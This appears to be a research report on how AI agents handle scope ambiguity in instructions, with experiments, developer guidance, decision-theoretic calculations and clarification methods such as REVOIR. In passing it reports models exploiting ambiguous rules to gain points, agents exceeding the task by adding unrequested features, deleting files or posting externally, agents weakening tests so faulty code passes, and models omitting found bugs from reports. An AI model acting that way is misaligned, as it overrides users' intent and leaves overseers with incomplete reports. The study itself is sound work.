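Another experiment in the study concerns the scope of "and" and "or". In a card game, a player earns 10 points if the card is diamond-shaped and has a white background or has the letter H, and 90 points otherwise. The card in play is heart-shaped and black, with an H on it. The rule has two readings:

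- (diamond and white) or H: the condition is met, so the player earns 10 points.
- diamond and (white or H): the condition is not met, so the player earns 90 points.

The instructions told the model to get as many points as it could. Each case also appeared with the two amounts swapped, so a model that always used the same reading would average 50 on a scale from 0 (always the lower amount) to 100 (always the higher). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, averaged 69.8, so it often switched to whichever reading gave more points. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 51.4, not significantly different from 50. Yet Llama usually gave a single item when asked for "some", while Claude generally gave more. A model that interprets one kind of ambiguity cooperatively may therefore not do so with another.

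In these experiments the models only state a number, so they are less direct evidence than tests in which agents carry out tasks.

### What older scores leave open

Newer models have replaced all the ones discussed so far, so the old scores cannot show how well current models judge scope. The best system that Aruta and colleagues tested in 2026 got most of the items with two readings right, which shows that the zero from 2023 is out of date. The two results do not measure a rate of progress, because the 2026 tests used a different logic and different sentences from those of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues.

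GPT-4 already scored 98% on the test of preferred readings, which leaves almost no room to distinguish newer models. The loophole results do not predict how current models behave, because that depends on how developers have trained them to handle conflicting instructions. More capable models are not necessarily more cooperative. Among the Qwen models that Choi and colleagues tested, the larger ones tended to give away fewer items.

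*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people with GPT-5, a 2025 model, on the related problem of judging whether "they" refers to one person or several. In 34 items, the answer depended on the wider online discussion. In one version of the test, GPT-5 could open that discussion through a link, but it did so for only 14 of the 34. An agent told to "Book a room for every interview" could fail in the same way if it booked one shared room without opening the calendar and so missed that two of the interviews overlap.

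## Reading instructions narrowly or broadly by default

An agent told to "Book a room for every interview" can't always tell from the calendar whether the user wants one shared room or a different room for each. If the three interviews are on different days and the user has never mentioned a preference, either would work. The agent then needs a default, a rule for picking a reading when the context doesn't settle it. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) calls the gaps between a user's prompt and the real situation "unknowns". When Claude runs into one, it acts on its best guess of what the user wants. An agent can't always ask, since there may be nobody to answer when it works overnight.

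### Four possible defaults

An agent could follow the literal wording, act on as few items as possible, choose the meaning most users have in mind, or do whatever serves the evident purpose. These rules can give different results:

| Request | Literal wording | Fewest items | Most common meaning | Evident purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the survey to some customers | One customer or more | One customer | Several customers | Enough customers for a useful result |
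| Don't delete all the logs | Keep some, or delete none | Delete none | Probably keep some | Depends on whether the user needs space or records |
| Book a room for every interview | One room or several | One room | Unclear, because the cues conflict | Rooms that suit the people and the timetable |

Following the literal wording is less predictable than it sounds, because the wording often allows several outcomes. An ambiguous sentence has more than one literal meaning, and "some customers" literally covers any number from one up. An agent with another goal can then choose whichever outcome suits that goal, as Llama 3.1 did when it handed over a single gold ring.

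Acting on the fewest items usually leaves mistakes that are easy to repair. The user can ask the agent to do the rest, but can't unsend an email. One exception is when a company asks an agent to cancel the door passes of staff who have left, and the agent cancels only those on this month's list. People who left earlier can still get in. "Fewest" also depends on what the agent counts. Reserving one room from Monday to Friday uses fewer rooms than reserving three rooms for an hour each, but it takes up many more hours.

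An agent that always chooses the most common meaning misreads the fewest requests, if it knows what most users mean. Nobody has collected evidence of what most users mean by the room request. An agent that tries to serve the purpose of a request can succeed even when the wording is poor, but it has to infer the purpose first, and a wrong guess can lead it to do things that no reading of the request covers.

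### When a broad reading is worth the risk

A short calculation shows when each rule makes sense. Let p be the probability that the user meant the broader reading, O the harm of acting on too many items, and U the harm of acting on too few.

1. An agent that reads broadly is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × O.
2. An agent that reads narrowly is wrong with probability p, so its expected harm is p × U.
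3. Reading broadly is better when p × U is greater than (1 − p) × O, which means when p is greater than O ÷ (O + U).

With invented values for the harms, the threshold varies widely:

| Task | O | U | Read broadly if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat the headings in a draft | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Delete logs that have no backup | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| Cancel the passes of staff who have left | 1 | 4 | 20% |

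In the earlier example with a full disk, the probability that the user wanted some logs deleted was 95%. That is just enough to justify deletion if a wrong deletion is 19 times as bad as a needless refusal. If the logs have a backup, a wrong deletion does much less harm, so the agent can delete with less certainty.

Choosing the most common meaning works best when acting on too many items is as bad as acting on too few. When acting on too many does far more harm, the agent should act on the fewest items the request allows. Evidence about the purpose of the request changes how likely each reading is. No single rule suits every task, but an agent that knows which actions are hard to undo can default to the narrow reading for those.

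Without guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 may delete files or post to outside services. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction that encourages the model to take local, reversible actions freely, but to check with the user before actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or visible to others.

### How developers describe their models

Developers publish guides to how each model tends to interpret a prompt. Anthropic's guides describe a default that has shifted back and forth between narrow and broad readings. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic told customers who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier versions that they might now have to ask for it. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 nevertheless tended to add files and features that nobody had requested. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* then told users to expect a more literal reading of their instructions.

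Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* is the most specific about how many items an instruction covers. According to the guide, this model applies an instruction about one item to that item alone and doesn't infer requests the user didn't make. A user who types "Put the date in the file name" should therefore expect a date on the current file only. Anthropic recommends stating the scope, for example "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one". It presents the literal reading as an advantage for automated pipelines, where customers want the same behaviour every time.

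The tendency is stronger at lower effort, a setting that controls how much work the model puts into a request. A customer who lowers the setting to save money may therefore also get narrower readings. High effort can have the opposite effect, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* supplies wording to stop that model from tidying up code without being asked. Fable 5 also occasionally drafted an email that nobody had requested, or made backup copies of a project's code as a precaution. These are small cases of over-application, since a user can ignore a draft, though sending the email would be worse.

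The main risk with Opus 5 is again that the model does too much. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that it may add steps or apply its own judgment about what the task should be. For narrow tasks, the company suggests an instruction that begins "Deliver what was asked, at the scope intended" and tells the model not to narrow or widen the task quietly, and to check with the user only when different readings would lead to materially different work. This discourages the model from replacing the user's goal with one it judges better. It helps less with "Book a room for every interview", where the model has to work out which scope the user intended.

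Newer models have changed again. Anthropic lists "initiative and scope" among the differences between Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's own entry mentions literal instruction following. The list for Fable 5.2 includes approvals and "caution that builds up". The list for Opus 5.5 has no entry on scope, so the advice for Opus 5 may still apply. Anthropic tells customers to treat advice that names one model as measured on that model, and to test it before using it with another.

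OpenAI's *Model guidance* likewise says that GPT-5.5, one of the company's older models, interprets prompts "in a literal and thorough manner". It advises customers to describe the result they want, the side effects they allow and the point at which the model should stop. Under one of its sample instructions, the model runs one broad search for ordinary questions and answers from the top results if they are good enough. It searches again if, among other reasons, the user asked for exhaustive coverage. "Find studies on sleep and memory" may therefore return whatever the first search finds, while "Find all the studies on sleep and memory" justifies more searching.

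The default also depends on the developer who builds a product around the model. Anthropic offers developers two opposite instructions. One tells Claude to infer the most useful likely action and carry it out when the user's intent is unclear. The other tells it to give information and recommendations, and to edit nothing without an explicit request. If a user types "Can you suggest some changes to this function?", one product might rewrite the function and another might list ideas. Users seldom see these instructions, so they may not know which default applies.

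The guides give each company's view of its own models, mostly in words like "can", "might" and "tends to", without error rates. They are evidence that both kinds of mistake occur often enough to need advice, but they don't show which is more common.

### What the companies want their models to do

Under Anthropic's constitution, a description of how the company wants Claude to behave that was published in January 2026, Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. In one of its examples, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, so giving only one can be too literal. In another, someone who wants help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal.

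Both examples fit the calculation above. Four extra words take the user a second to read, so O is close to zero and a broad reading is best even if the user probably wanted just one. Unwanted changes to an essay take time to find and undo, so O is higher. The room request is harder than either because two unnecessary bookings would keep colleagues out of those rooms, but a single shared room may be useless.

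OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, asks models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. When the intent remains unclear, it favours a robust answer or a safe guess, with the assumptions stated. An agent that books one room would then tell the user it assumed the interviews could share a room, so the user can correct it before the first candidate arrives.

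Anthropic staff have also advised users to write fewer rules. Willison (2026), a software developer who interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the company's Claude Code team, reports their tip to let Fable use its own judgment. For example, they think it is better to let the model decide when automated tests are worthwhile than to tell it to run them only for "larger features" and not for small changes to text or design. Even a rule about "larger features" has borderline cases, so the model has to use some judgment either way. But a model that decides for itself is less predictable, and Anthropic saw predictability as the advantage of Opus 4.8's literal reading of instructions.

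### Permissions and prohibitions

A narrow reading of an instruction to do something leads to fewer actions. With instructions about what an agent may or may not do, a narrow reading can lead to more:

| Instruction | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| You may delete temporary files | Those in the open folder | Those anywhere on the computer |
| Don't edit the settings files | Those in the open folder | Those anywhere on the computer |

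The cautious choice is to read permissions narrowly and prohibitions broadly. An agent that reads both narrowly would avoid deleting too much, but it might edit something the user meant to protect.

It can also be unclear whether a permission covers one occasion or many. Suppose an agent asks whether it can delete an old folder, and the user answers "Yes, go ahead". The agent later finds a similar folder. On the narrow reading, it has permission to delete only the first. It would have to interrupt the user again, but the user looked at the first folder before agreeing and has never seen the second.

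If an agent reads "Don't delete all the logs" as a ban on deleting any, it protects the records but blocks a clean-up the user may have wanted. The same problem affects prohibitions that people word more broadly than they mean. A programmer may write "Never change the tests" to stop an agent from weakening them so that a faulty program passes. Read strictly, the rule also stops the agent from correcting a spelling mistake in a test. But if the agent reads the rule loosely, it has to decide which changes are harmless, and the programmer may have written the rule to prevent such decisions.

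OpenAI recommends keeping words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules and actions that should never happen. For judgment calls, it advises customers to write rules that state when to do something. If customers follow this advice, an agent can read every "never" strictly with little downside. But many don't, and OpenAI notes that older prompts often use such words just to control how the model works.

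Knowing the reason for a prohibition can reduce the drawbacks of reading it strictly. Anthropic contrasts "NEVER use ellipses" with a version explaining that a speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce ellipses. With the bare rule, a model has to guess whether it may keep an ellipsis in a quotation. With the explanation, it can tell that it should not, because the engine cannot pronounce a quoted ellipsis either. The model also has reason to avoid other symbols that the engine might be unable to pronounce, and to use ellipses in a separate document that won't be read aloud.

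### Bugs found but not reported

Anthropic has documented a case of under-application in code review, where a model searches a program for mistakes. Customers had written instructions such as "only report high-severity issues" or "be conservative" for earlier models. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.8 may follow such instructions more faithfully, searching just as thoroughly and finding the bugs but leaving out the ones it considers too minor.

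The newer model can look worse to someone who measures only the reports. Suppose a program has ten bugs. The older model finds six and reports all of them, including four minor ones, so its measured recall is 60%. The newer model finds eight but reports only the three it considers severe, so its measured recall is 30%. Anthropic gives no figures of its own, and it has an interest in attributing a lower score to the customer's prompt. A customer could check this explanation by running the same model on the same code with and without the restriction.

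The word "only" restricts the reports to high-severity bugs, but "high-severity" is vague. Older models read the instruction loosely and reported minor bugs too, so customers didn't notice the problem and may have come to rely on the extra reports. Anthropic suggests asking the model to report every issue, with its estimated severity and the model's confidence, and then filtering the list in a separate step. A customer who wants a single step should define the threshold, for example by asking for any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result.

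Anthropic's guide to Opus 5 includes the same advice, although that model is otherwise more likely to widen a task. So a model can do too much in one part of a job and report too little in another.

### Wording a request so that the default does not matter

Users can avoid most of these problems by stating how many things they mean and whether they are the same ones in each case:

| Unclear request | One meaning | Another meaning |
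|---|---|---|
| Book a room for every interview | Book one room and use it for all three interviews | Book three rooms, a different one for each interview |
| Don't delete all the logs | Don't delete any logs | Keep this month's logs and delete the rest |
| Email the applicants | Send one email addressed to all the applicants | Send each applicant a separate email |
| Put the date in the file name | Put the date in this file's name only | Put the date in the name of every report from now on |
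| Archive all the invoices | Archive the 14 invoices in the open folder | Archive every invoice in the company's account, including earlier years |

Exact numbers also help the agent catch mistakes. If the user writes "the 14 invoices in the open folder" and the agent finds 30, it can tell before archiving anything that either it or the user has made a mistake, which it couldn't do if the user had written "all the invoices."

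"Keep this month's logs and delete the rest" is clear partly because it has no "not" for a quantifier to interact with. For formatting, Anthropic similarly advises telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do. When a prohibition is necessary, "any" is safer than "all".

A short reason can settle a question the user didn't think of. Anthropic suggests naming the larger task, the people it is for and what the result will let them do. "Book a room for every interview. The camera has to stay set up all week" implies one shared room without mentioning the number of rooms. The reason also helps if the agent has to change the plan. If no room is free all week, the agent should look for one with space for the camera, because three separate rooms would be a poor substitute.

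Examples help too, but they can suggest limits the user didn't intend. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 picks up patterns from fewer examples than earlier models did. If every example in a prompt shows an agent changing one file, the model may conclude that it should change only one. Adding an example where several files should change, and another where none should, makes that conclusion less likely.

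Anthropic also recommends showing a prompt to a colleague who has little context and asking whether they could follow it. But Kurtzman and MacDonald found that people rarely notice scope ambiguities, so a colleague may say that "Book a room for every interview" is clear and still have the wrong number of rooms in mind. A better test of scope is to ask, "How many rooms would you book?"

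## Deciding whether to act, ask or cover several readings

An agent may be unable to tell whether "Book a room for every interview" means one shared room or a separate room for each. Instead of relying on a default, it can ask the user, look for more evidence, or do something that suits both readings. Asking takes the user's time, so the agent needs a way to decide when the answer is worth it.

### When a question is worth its cost

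Suppose the agent has listed two readings and thinks one is more likely. Let p be the probability that the more likely reading is wrong, L the loss from acting on the wrong reading, and c the loss from asking a question that settles the matter.

1. If the agent acts on its best guess, the expected loss is p × L.
2. If it asks, it then acts on the right reading, so the only loss is c.
3. Asking is better when p × L is greater than c.

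This example uses invented numbers for the room request, in minutes of people's time. The agent thinks the user wants one shared room and has a 10% chance of being wrong. Asking a question takes 5 minutes, including the time the user needs to get back to other work.

If the user could fix a wrong booking in 4 minutes, the expected loss from acting is 0.4 minutes, and the agent should book the room. If a wrong booking would leave candidates without a room and require 400 minutes of rescheduling, the expected loss is 40 minutes, and the agent should ask. Acting and asking are equally good when a mistake takes 50 minutes to fix. If a mistake takes only 4 minutes to fix, the agent should act even when both readings are equally likely, because the expected loss is then 2 minutes.

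When the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm, the expected loss from acting is the smaller of the two expected harms compared earlier. These are (1 − b) × O for a broad reading and b × U for a narrow one, where b is the chance that the user meant the broad reading. For the logs without a backup, with O = 19 for deleting too much and U = 1 for deleting too little, this gives:

| Chance that the user wants some logs deleted | Expected harm of deleting | Expected harm of not deleting | Most that an answer is worth |
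|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

Asking the user is more useful when the agent is 95% sure the logs should be deleted than when it is 50% sure. At 50%, the agent can leave the logs alone with little risk, but at 95%, deleting them and leaving them are equally bad. If asking carries a penalty of 0.7, the agent should ask at 95% but not at 50%. An agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below 90% would do the opposite, asking at 50% and deleting the logs at 95%.

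The value of information is the expected improvement from learning something before acting. Designers of software assistants used this kind of reasoning long before language models. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* illustrates it with LookOut, a program for scheduling meetings.

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model agent estimates the probability of each possible intent, simulates the answers to a question, and asks it only if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. In the paper's guessing game, naming the right animal earned 1 point and making the right medical diagnosis earned 10. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the agent kept asking about a diagnosis for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

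The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20 per question, it lost 0.96 points on average, while an agent that never asked would have averaged zero. The model's estimates of how much its questions would help were probably too high.

### What the calculation assumes

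The room calculation assumes that the agent's list includes the right reading and that the 10% estimate is accurate. It also assumes that the user answers promptly and correctly, and that nobody can repair a wrong booking for less than L.

The estimate of 10% doesn't have to be precise when the stakes are high. If a mistake would waste 400 minutes and a question takes 5, the agent should ask unless it is at least 98.75% sure. Precision matters more near the break-even point, where a model's stated confidence may not be accurate enough. Dong and colleagues found their models' probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for medical diagnoses.

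Users can also give wrong answers. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember users' preferences, models the answer as a signal with a fixed chance of being wrong. If that chance is e and the agent follows the answer, the expected time lost by asking is c + e × L, so asking is better than guessing only when (p − e) × L is greater than c. With e at 4%, a question about the 400-minute mistake still saves an expected 24 minutes, well above the 5 minutes it takes to ask. With e at 10%, the answer is no more reliable than the agent's own guess, so asking doesn't help, however high the stakes are.

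### REVOIR

In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, introduced REVOIR, a method that also considers whether the user can correct the agent afterwards. It needs no extra training. At each turn, it works like this:

1. A language model proposes several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. The program scales the scores so that they add up to 1 and treats them as probabilities.
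2. The model drafts an action and rates it against each possible intent. The weighted average, minus the action's cost, is the immediate value of acting.
3. If the user can correct the result, the program simulates the corrections. It adds the expected gain from acting again and subtracts the effort of making the correction.
4. The model drafts several questions. For each one, it simulates how a user with each intent would answer, updates the probabilities and estimates the value of acting on them. The average, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, is the value of asking.
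5. The agent asks the best question if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it acts.

Step 3 can reverse the decision about the rooms. Suppose a wrong booking wastes 400 minutes if the user doesn't notice it in time, but only 20 if the user spots it and tells the agent. If the user always spots it, the expected loss from acting is 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes, which is less than the loss from asking. But if the user overlooks more than about 8% of such mistakes, asking is better again. REVOIR sets the chance of a correction equal to its own uncertainty about what the user wants, and does not estimate how often users overlook mistakes.

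Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. In one setting with a small Llama model, REVOIR asked an average of 5.6 questions when its first answer was final. When the user could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about equally good. The tests penalized only words beyond a set length, so short questions carried no penalty. They therefore show that REVOIR can rely on corrections, but not that it correctly weighs the burden of interrupting someone.

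The other test, ADAPT, consists of household cooking tasks in which a simulated user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Some versions of REVOIR saw examples of other people's preferences:

| Method | Preferences satisfied: familiar users / new users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% / 28.6% | 0 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask questions | 44.1% / 42.9% | nearly 10 |
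| Always ask | 52.1% / 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% / 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% / 56.0% | about 2 |
| Model that knows the preferences | 65.5% / 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR with examples beat the fine-tuned policy by 13 to 15 percentage points while asking about a fifth as many questions. For familiar users, its examples included the preferences of the person it was serving, so the comparison for new users is fairer. With new users, REVOIR scored 56.0% and the fine-tuned policy scored 42.9%. The fine-tuned policy also had no incentive to limit its questions.

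These figures are for versions of REVOIR that track each preference separately. Without examples, versions that compared whole sets of preferences satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ordinary prompting. How an agent represents its uncertainty can matter as much as its rule for asking. For the room request, an agent could estimate separately whether the interviews share a room, how large the rooms must be and whether they need a camera.

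Giving a model more reasoning effort did not produce the same behaviour. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort with ReAct, a common prompting method that alternates reasoning and actions. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and irregularly. The researchers think it spent the extra reasoning on composing an answer rather than considering whether a question would help. Customers should therefore not expect a higher effort setting to make the agent check ambiguous requests with the user more often.

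### Value of information and information gain

Many systems choose questions by information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about what the user wants. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum covers all the possibilities, and the result is in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits. Information gain ignores what a mistake would cost, so it can favour the wrong question. Suppose the agent booking the rooms is also unsure what to call the calendar entry:

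| Question | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a mistake | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Interview" or "Candidate meeting" as the title? | 50% | 1 minute | 1 bit | 0.5 minutes |
| One shared room or three different ones? | 10% | 400 minutes | 0.47 bits | 40 minutes |

An agent that maximises information gain would ask about the title. If it instead weighed the value of information against the 5 minutes each question takes, it would ask about the rooms and choose the title itself.

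Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their method, in which the only reward is certainty about the user's intent. They also tested a version of REVOIR that uses information gain. In the setting where REVOIR asked 5.6 questions, this version asked 9.1, and its answers scored 0.54 out of 1 against REVOIR's 0.55. When users could make corrections, its best score was slightly higher than REVOIR's, 0.58 against 0.57, but it needed nearly twice as many questions and corrections. The main advantage of value of information in these tests was saving the user effort.

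Information gain is easier to use when nobody can estimate how much harm a mistake would do. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how much its answer shifts the model's probabilities towards the user's true goal. In an example from online retail, the agent asks for missing details after one of its commands fails. Waiting for a failed command would not help with scope, because a booking system would accept either one shared room or three different ones.

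### Alternatives to asking

Before asking, an agent should see what it can find out for itself. It can check the calendar for overlaps and look at past interview rounds. If all the earlier rounds used the boardroom, the request is more likely to mean one shared room. If this evidence lowers the chance of error from 10% to 1%, the expected loss from a 400-minute mistake falls from 40 minutes to 4, and a 5-minute question is no longer worthwhile.

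The agent can also preview its action. For "Archive all the invoices", it might write "This will archive the 14 invoices in the open folder and leave 212 in other folders". The second number matters because a list of affected items can show the user that the agent has included too much, but not what it has left out. Waiting for approval interrupts the user much as a question does, and the preview offers little protection if the user approves without reading it.

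Previewing what an agent would do in concrete cases is also useful for standing instructions. In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) built a system in which members of an online community design a bot together by looking at examples of what it would do. Participants found that these examples revealed more possible improvements than standard test cases did. Given the instruction "If a server goes down, stop the release", an agent could describe what it would do if only the backup server failed.

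The agent can also do one item and show the result. If the user wants dates in file names, one renamed file shows the format and position of the date, but not whether the agent will rename the other files too. The room request has the same problem, because booking Room 4 for the first interview fits both readings. The readings differ only from the second booking on, so the agent would have to show at least two.

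A reversible action reduces the harm from a mistake. The agent could put a provisional hold on three rooms until noon and release two if the user wants only one, though colleagues couldn't use the extra rooms that morning. Moving logs to a recycle folder for 30 days allows a mistaken deletion to be undone, but the logs still take up disk space, and the deletion becomes permanent if nobody checks the folder in that time.

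Some actions satisfy both readings, but the agent has to check that they also serve the user's purpose. In the earlier request "Free up 20 gigabytes, but don't delete all the logs", suppose the ten logs take up 3 gigabytes each:

| Action | Keep some | Delete none | Space freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete nothing | Complies | Complies | 0 GB |
| Delete seven logs | Complies | Fails | 21 GB |
| Compress all ten to a fifth of their size | Complies | Complies | 24 GB |

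Compressing the logs satisfies both readings and, unlike leaving them as they are, frees enough space. To find this option, the agent has to consider what the user would want to achieve on each reading. It should also check that whoever needs the logs can open compressed files.

Covering several readings is easier when the user wants information. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked models who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film. With its reasoning turned up, this model scored higher by answering directly than any of the methods that asked questions did. However, the scoring favoured covering several readings because it did not penalise long answers. Reading about an extra film takes a few seconds, but an agent that booked four rooms to cover both readings of the room request would inconvenience other people.

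The agent can also give a provisional answer and a question together. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a study in which 12 people used a health assistant that did this. Six preferred the answer and the questions in separate columns, and four preferred a single column. They all wanted the answer open from the start, and some had not realised they could expand a collapsed one. An agent that writes "I've booked Room 4 for all three interviews. Would you prefer separate rooms?" should therefore put the booking where the user will see it.

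### Wording the question

A clarifying question can repeat the ambiguity it is meant to resolve. "Do you want a room for every interview?" does not help, because "yes" could mean one shared room or a separate room for each. The agent should describe what it would do on each reading and let the user choose.

Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, developed a systematic way to write such questions. Their tool, Socrates, starts with a set of computer programs that all fit the user's examples:

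1. It looks for a simple situation in which many of the programs would behave differently.
2. It groups the programs by what they would do in that situation.
3. It merges the groups into at most four options of similar size and describes each in plain language.

One of its questions concerns a table with several rows for the same user. The program could return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. Like the room question, it is about how many results there should be and what each one covers.

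The options an agent offers must not overlap, and together they must cover every program on the list. "One room" and "a room for each interview" overlap, because a shared room also gives each interview a room. "One room for all three" and "three different rooms" don't overlap, but they leave out a user who would be happy with either, so the agent should offer that as a third option.

Socrates scores a question by the share of candidates that it is sure to eliminate:

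1 − (candidates in the largest group ÷ all candidates)

This helps with requests that have many readings, such as the five for "Send every translation of a report to two reviewers". The agent could ask whether all the translations should go to the same two reviewers or whether the reviewers may differ. Three readings fit the first answer and two fit the second, so either answer rules out at least two of the five. The question is also easier to understand than a choice between five detailed descriptions. Like information gain, the score doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, so an agent would still have to check that the remaining readings matter to the user.

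In one study, 18 computer science students answered 88.5% of Socrates' multiple-choice questions correctly, but got 64.1% right when they had to work out the correct output for an example themselves. The questions took about 48 seconds each and the examples about 56, but the difference was not significant overall.

At 88.5% accuracy, about one answer in nine is still wrong. By the formula for unreliable answers, asking a question with that error rate would not help an agent that was already 90% sure of its reading. But these questions were about tables, images and nested data, and most people would find "one room or three?" much easier to answer.

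A good question about the rooms also gives the consequences of each option:

- **One room for all three interviews.** Room 4 is free all day, so the camera can stay set up, but if one interview runs late the next will have to wait.
- **Three different rooms.** Each interview can run over, but the interviewers will have to move the camera.
- **Either is fine.**

The agent should check these facts before it offers them, since a wrong one could lead the user to the wrong choice. Similar changes improve questions about other requests:

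| Poor question | Problem | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| So you don't want me to delete all the logs? | "No" could mean "no, don't delete them" or "no, that's wrong" | Should I keep all ten logs, or keep this month's three and delete the other seven? |
| Should I email all the applicants? | "Yes" does not say how many emails to send | Should I send one email that shows everyone's address, or a separate email to each applicant? |
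| Which files do you mean? | The user may not know what the choices are | Should I rename only this report, or all 12 reports in the folder? |

### Unclear answers and needless questions

Socrates removes every program that conflicts with an answer, so one wrong answer can eliminate the program the user wants. If users get each question right 88.5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they answer three in a row correctly only about 69% of the time. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (2022) describes a system that instead lowers the probability of conflicting programs, so a later answer can raise the right program's probability again.

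The same method works for the room request. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the user wants one shared room, but the user answers "three rooms". If users answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time, the probability that this user wants three rooms rises from 10% to about 68%. With 400 minutes at stake, the agent should confirm exactly what it will book: "I'll book Rooms 2, 4 and 5. Is that right?"

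When a user replies "whatever you think is right", it may mean that either result is fine, or that they haven't read the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a simulated user who gave such replies 20% of the time. With two Llama models, REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when its first answer was final, although it did not account for these replies. If the user can easily change the result, an agent that receives such a reply can act on its best guess and state its assumption. If the action is permanent, such as deleting logs without a backup, the agent should wait or choose a reversible alternative.

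Questions can also make users less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them answered two questions before each recommendation. Those who did were more satisfied with the assistant, but reviewed each recommendation for an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They also accepted 52% of the recommendations that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39% in the other group.

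People missed mistakes most often in the parts of a recommendation that the questions had covered. In one case, the assistant asked whether the user would install the lock personally or have someone else do it. It followed the answer but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, when the user needed it installed within one week. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in a part the questions had covered, compared with 43% when the mistake was in a part no question had covered.

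In theory, an agent that reasons correctly cannot end up worse off by learning something, apart from the time and effort of asking, because it can always ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for questions that change only what the agent knows. The questions in Zheng and colleagues' study also changed how users behaved. Some of the extra acceptance may have been reasonable, since recommendations that took account of users' answers suited them better. But an agent that has just asked "one room or three?" should still check that the rooms are large enough and free at the right times, because the user may not check.

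The study also shows that agents can't count on users to catch their mistakes. Even without questions, people accepted 39% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, far above the 8% at which asking about the rooms becomes better than relying on a correction. The decisions were imaginary, and people may check real bookings more carefully.

The timing of a question affects how much it disrupts or delays work. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research by Adamczyk and Bailey showing that when an interruption occurs changes how it affects a task. An agent that will work overnight should ask its questions before the user leaves. If a question comes up later, the agent can continue with work that both readings require, such as booking a room for the first interview, and put its remaining questions in one message.

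An agent can also interrupt the user less often by remembering answers. If a mistake wastes 4 minutes and has a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss is 0.4 minutes per booking, so a 5-minute question isn't worthwhile for one booking. It becomes worthwhile if the answer applies to at least 13 similar bookings, because the expected saving is then at least 5.2 minutes. In that case, the agent should ask about the user's general preference: "When you book several interviews, do you usually want them in the same room?" It also needs to notice when a new request differs from the usual ones, for example because two interviews overlap.

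## Training a model to handle several readings

For each request, REVOIR works out whether to ask a clarifying question, and it needs no extra training. Developers can also train a model to list the possible readings of a request or ask about them. This training requires examples in which the right behaviour varies, and a way to score the model's responses.

### Designing the data

If the interviews overlap in every training example of "Book a room for every interview", a model can learn that the phrase means separate rooms and never check the calendar. To prevent this, developers can pair the same request with situations that call for different readings, and add clearly worded requests as controls. A small set might look like this, with three interviews in each case:

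| Request | Situation | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Book a room for every interview | All three are at 10:00 | Book three rooms |
| Book a room for every interview | They follow one another, and a camera has to stay set up | Book one room |
| Book a room for every interview | They follow one another, nothing favours either reading, and a mistake would be costly | Ask |
| Book one room and use it for all three interviews | Same as the row above | Book one room |
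| Book three rooms, a different one for each interview | Same as the row above | Book three rooms |

A model that always books one room gets two of the five right, as does a model that always books three. A model that always asks gets one right. A model that carries out both readings at once, which would take four rooms, gets none right. A model that obeys clear wording but always takes the ambiguous request to mean one room gets three right.

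The set needs a sixth case, in which nothing favours either reading but the user can change the booking in seconds. In that case, the agent should book and state its assumption. Without this case, a model could learn to ask whenever the calendar doesn't show which reading is right, even when a mistake would be easy to fix.

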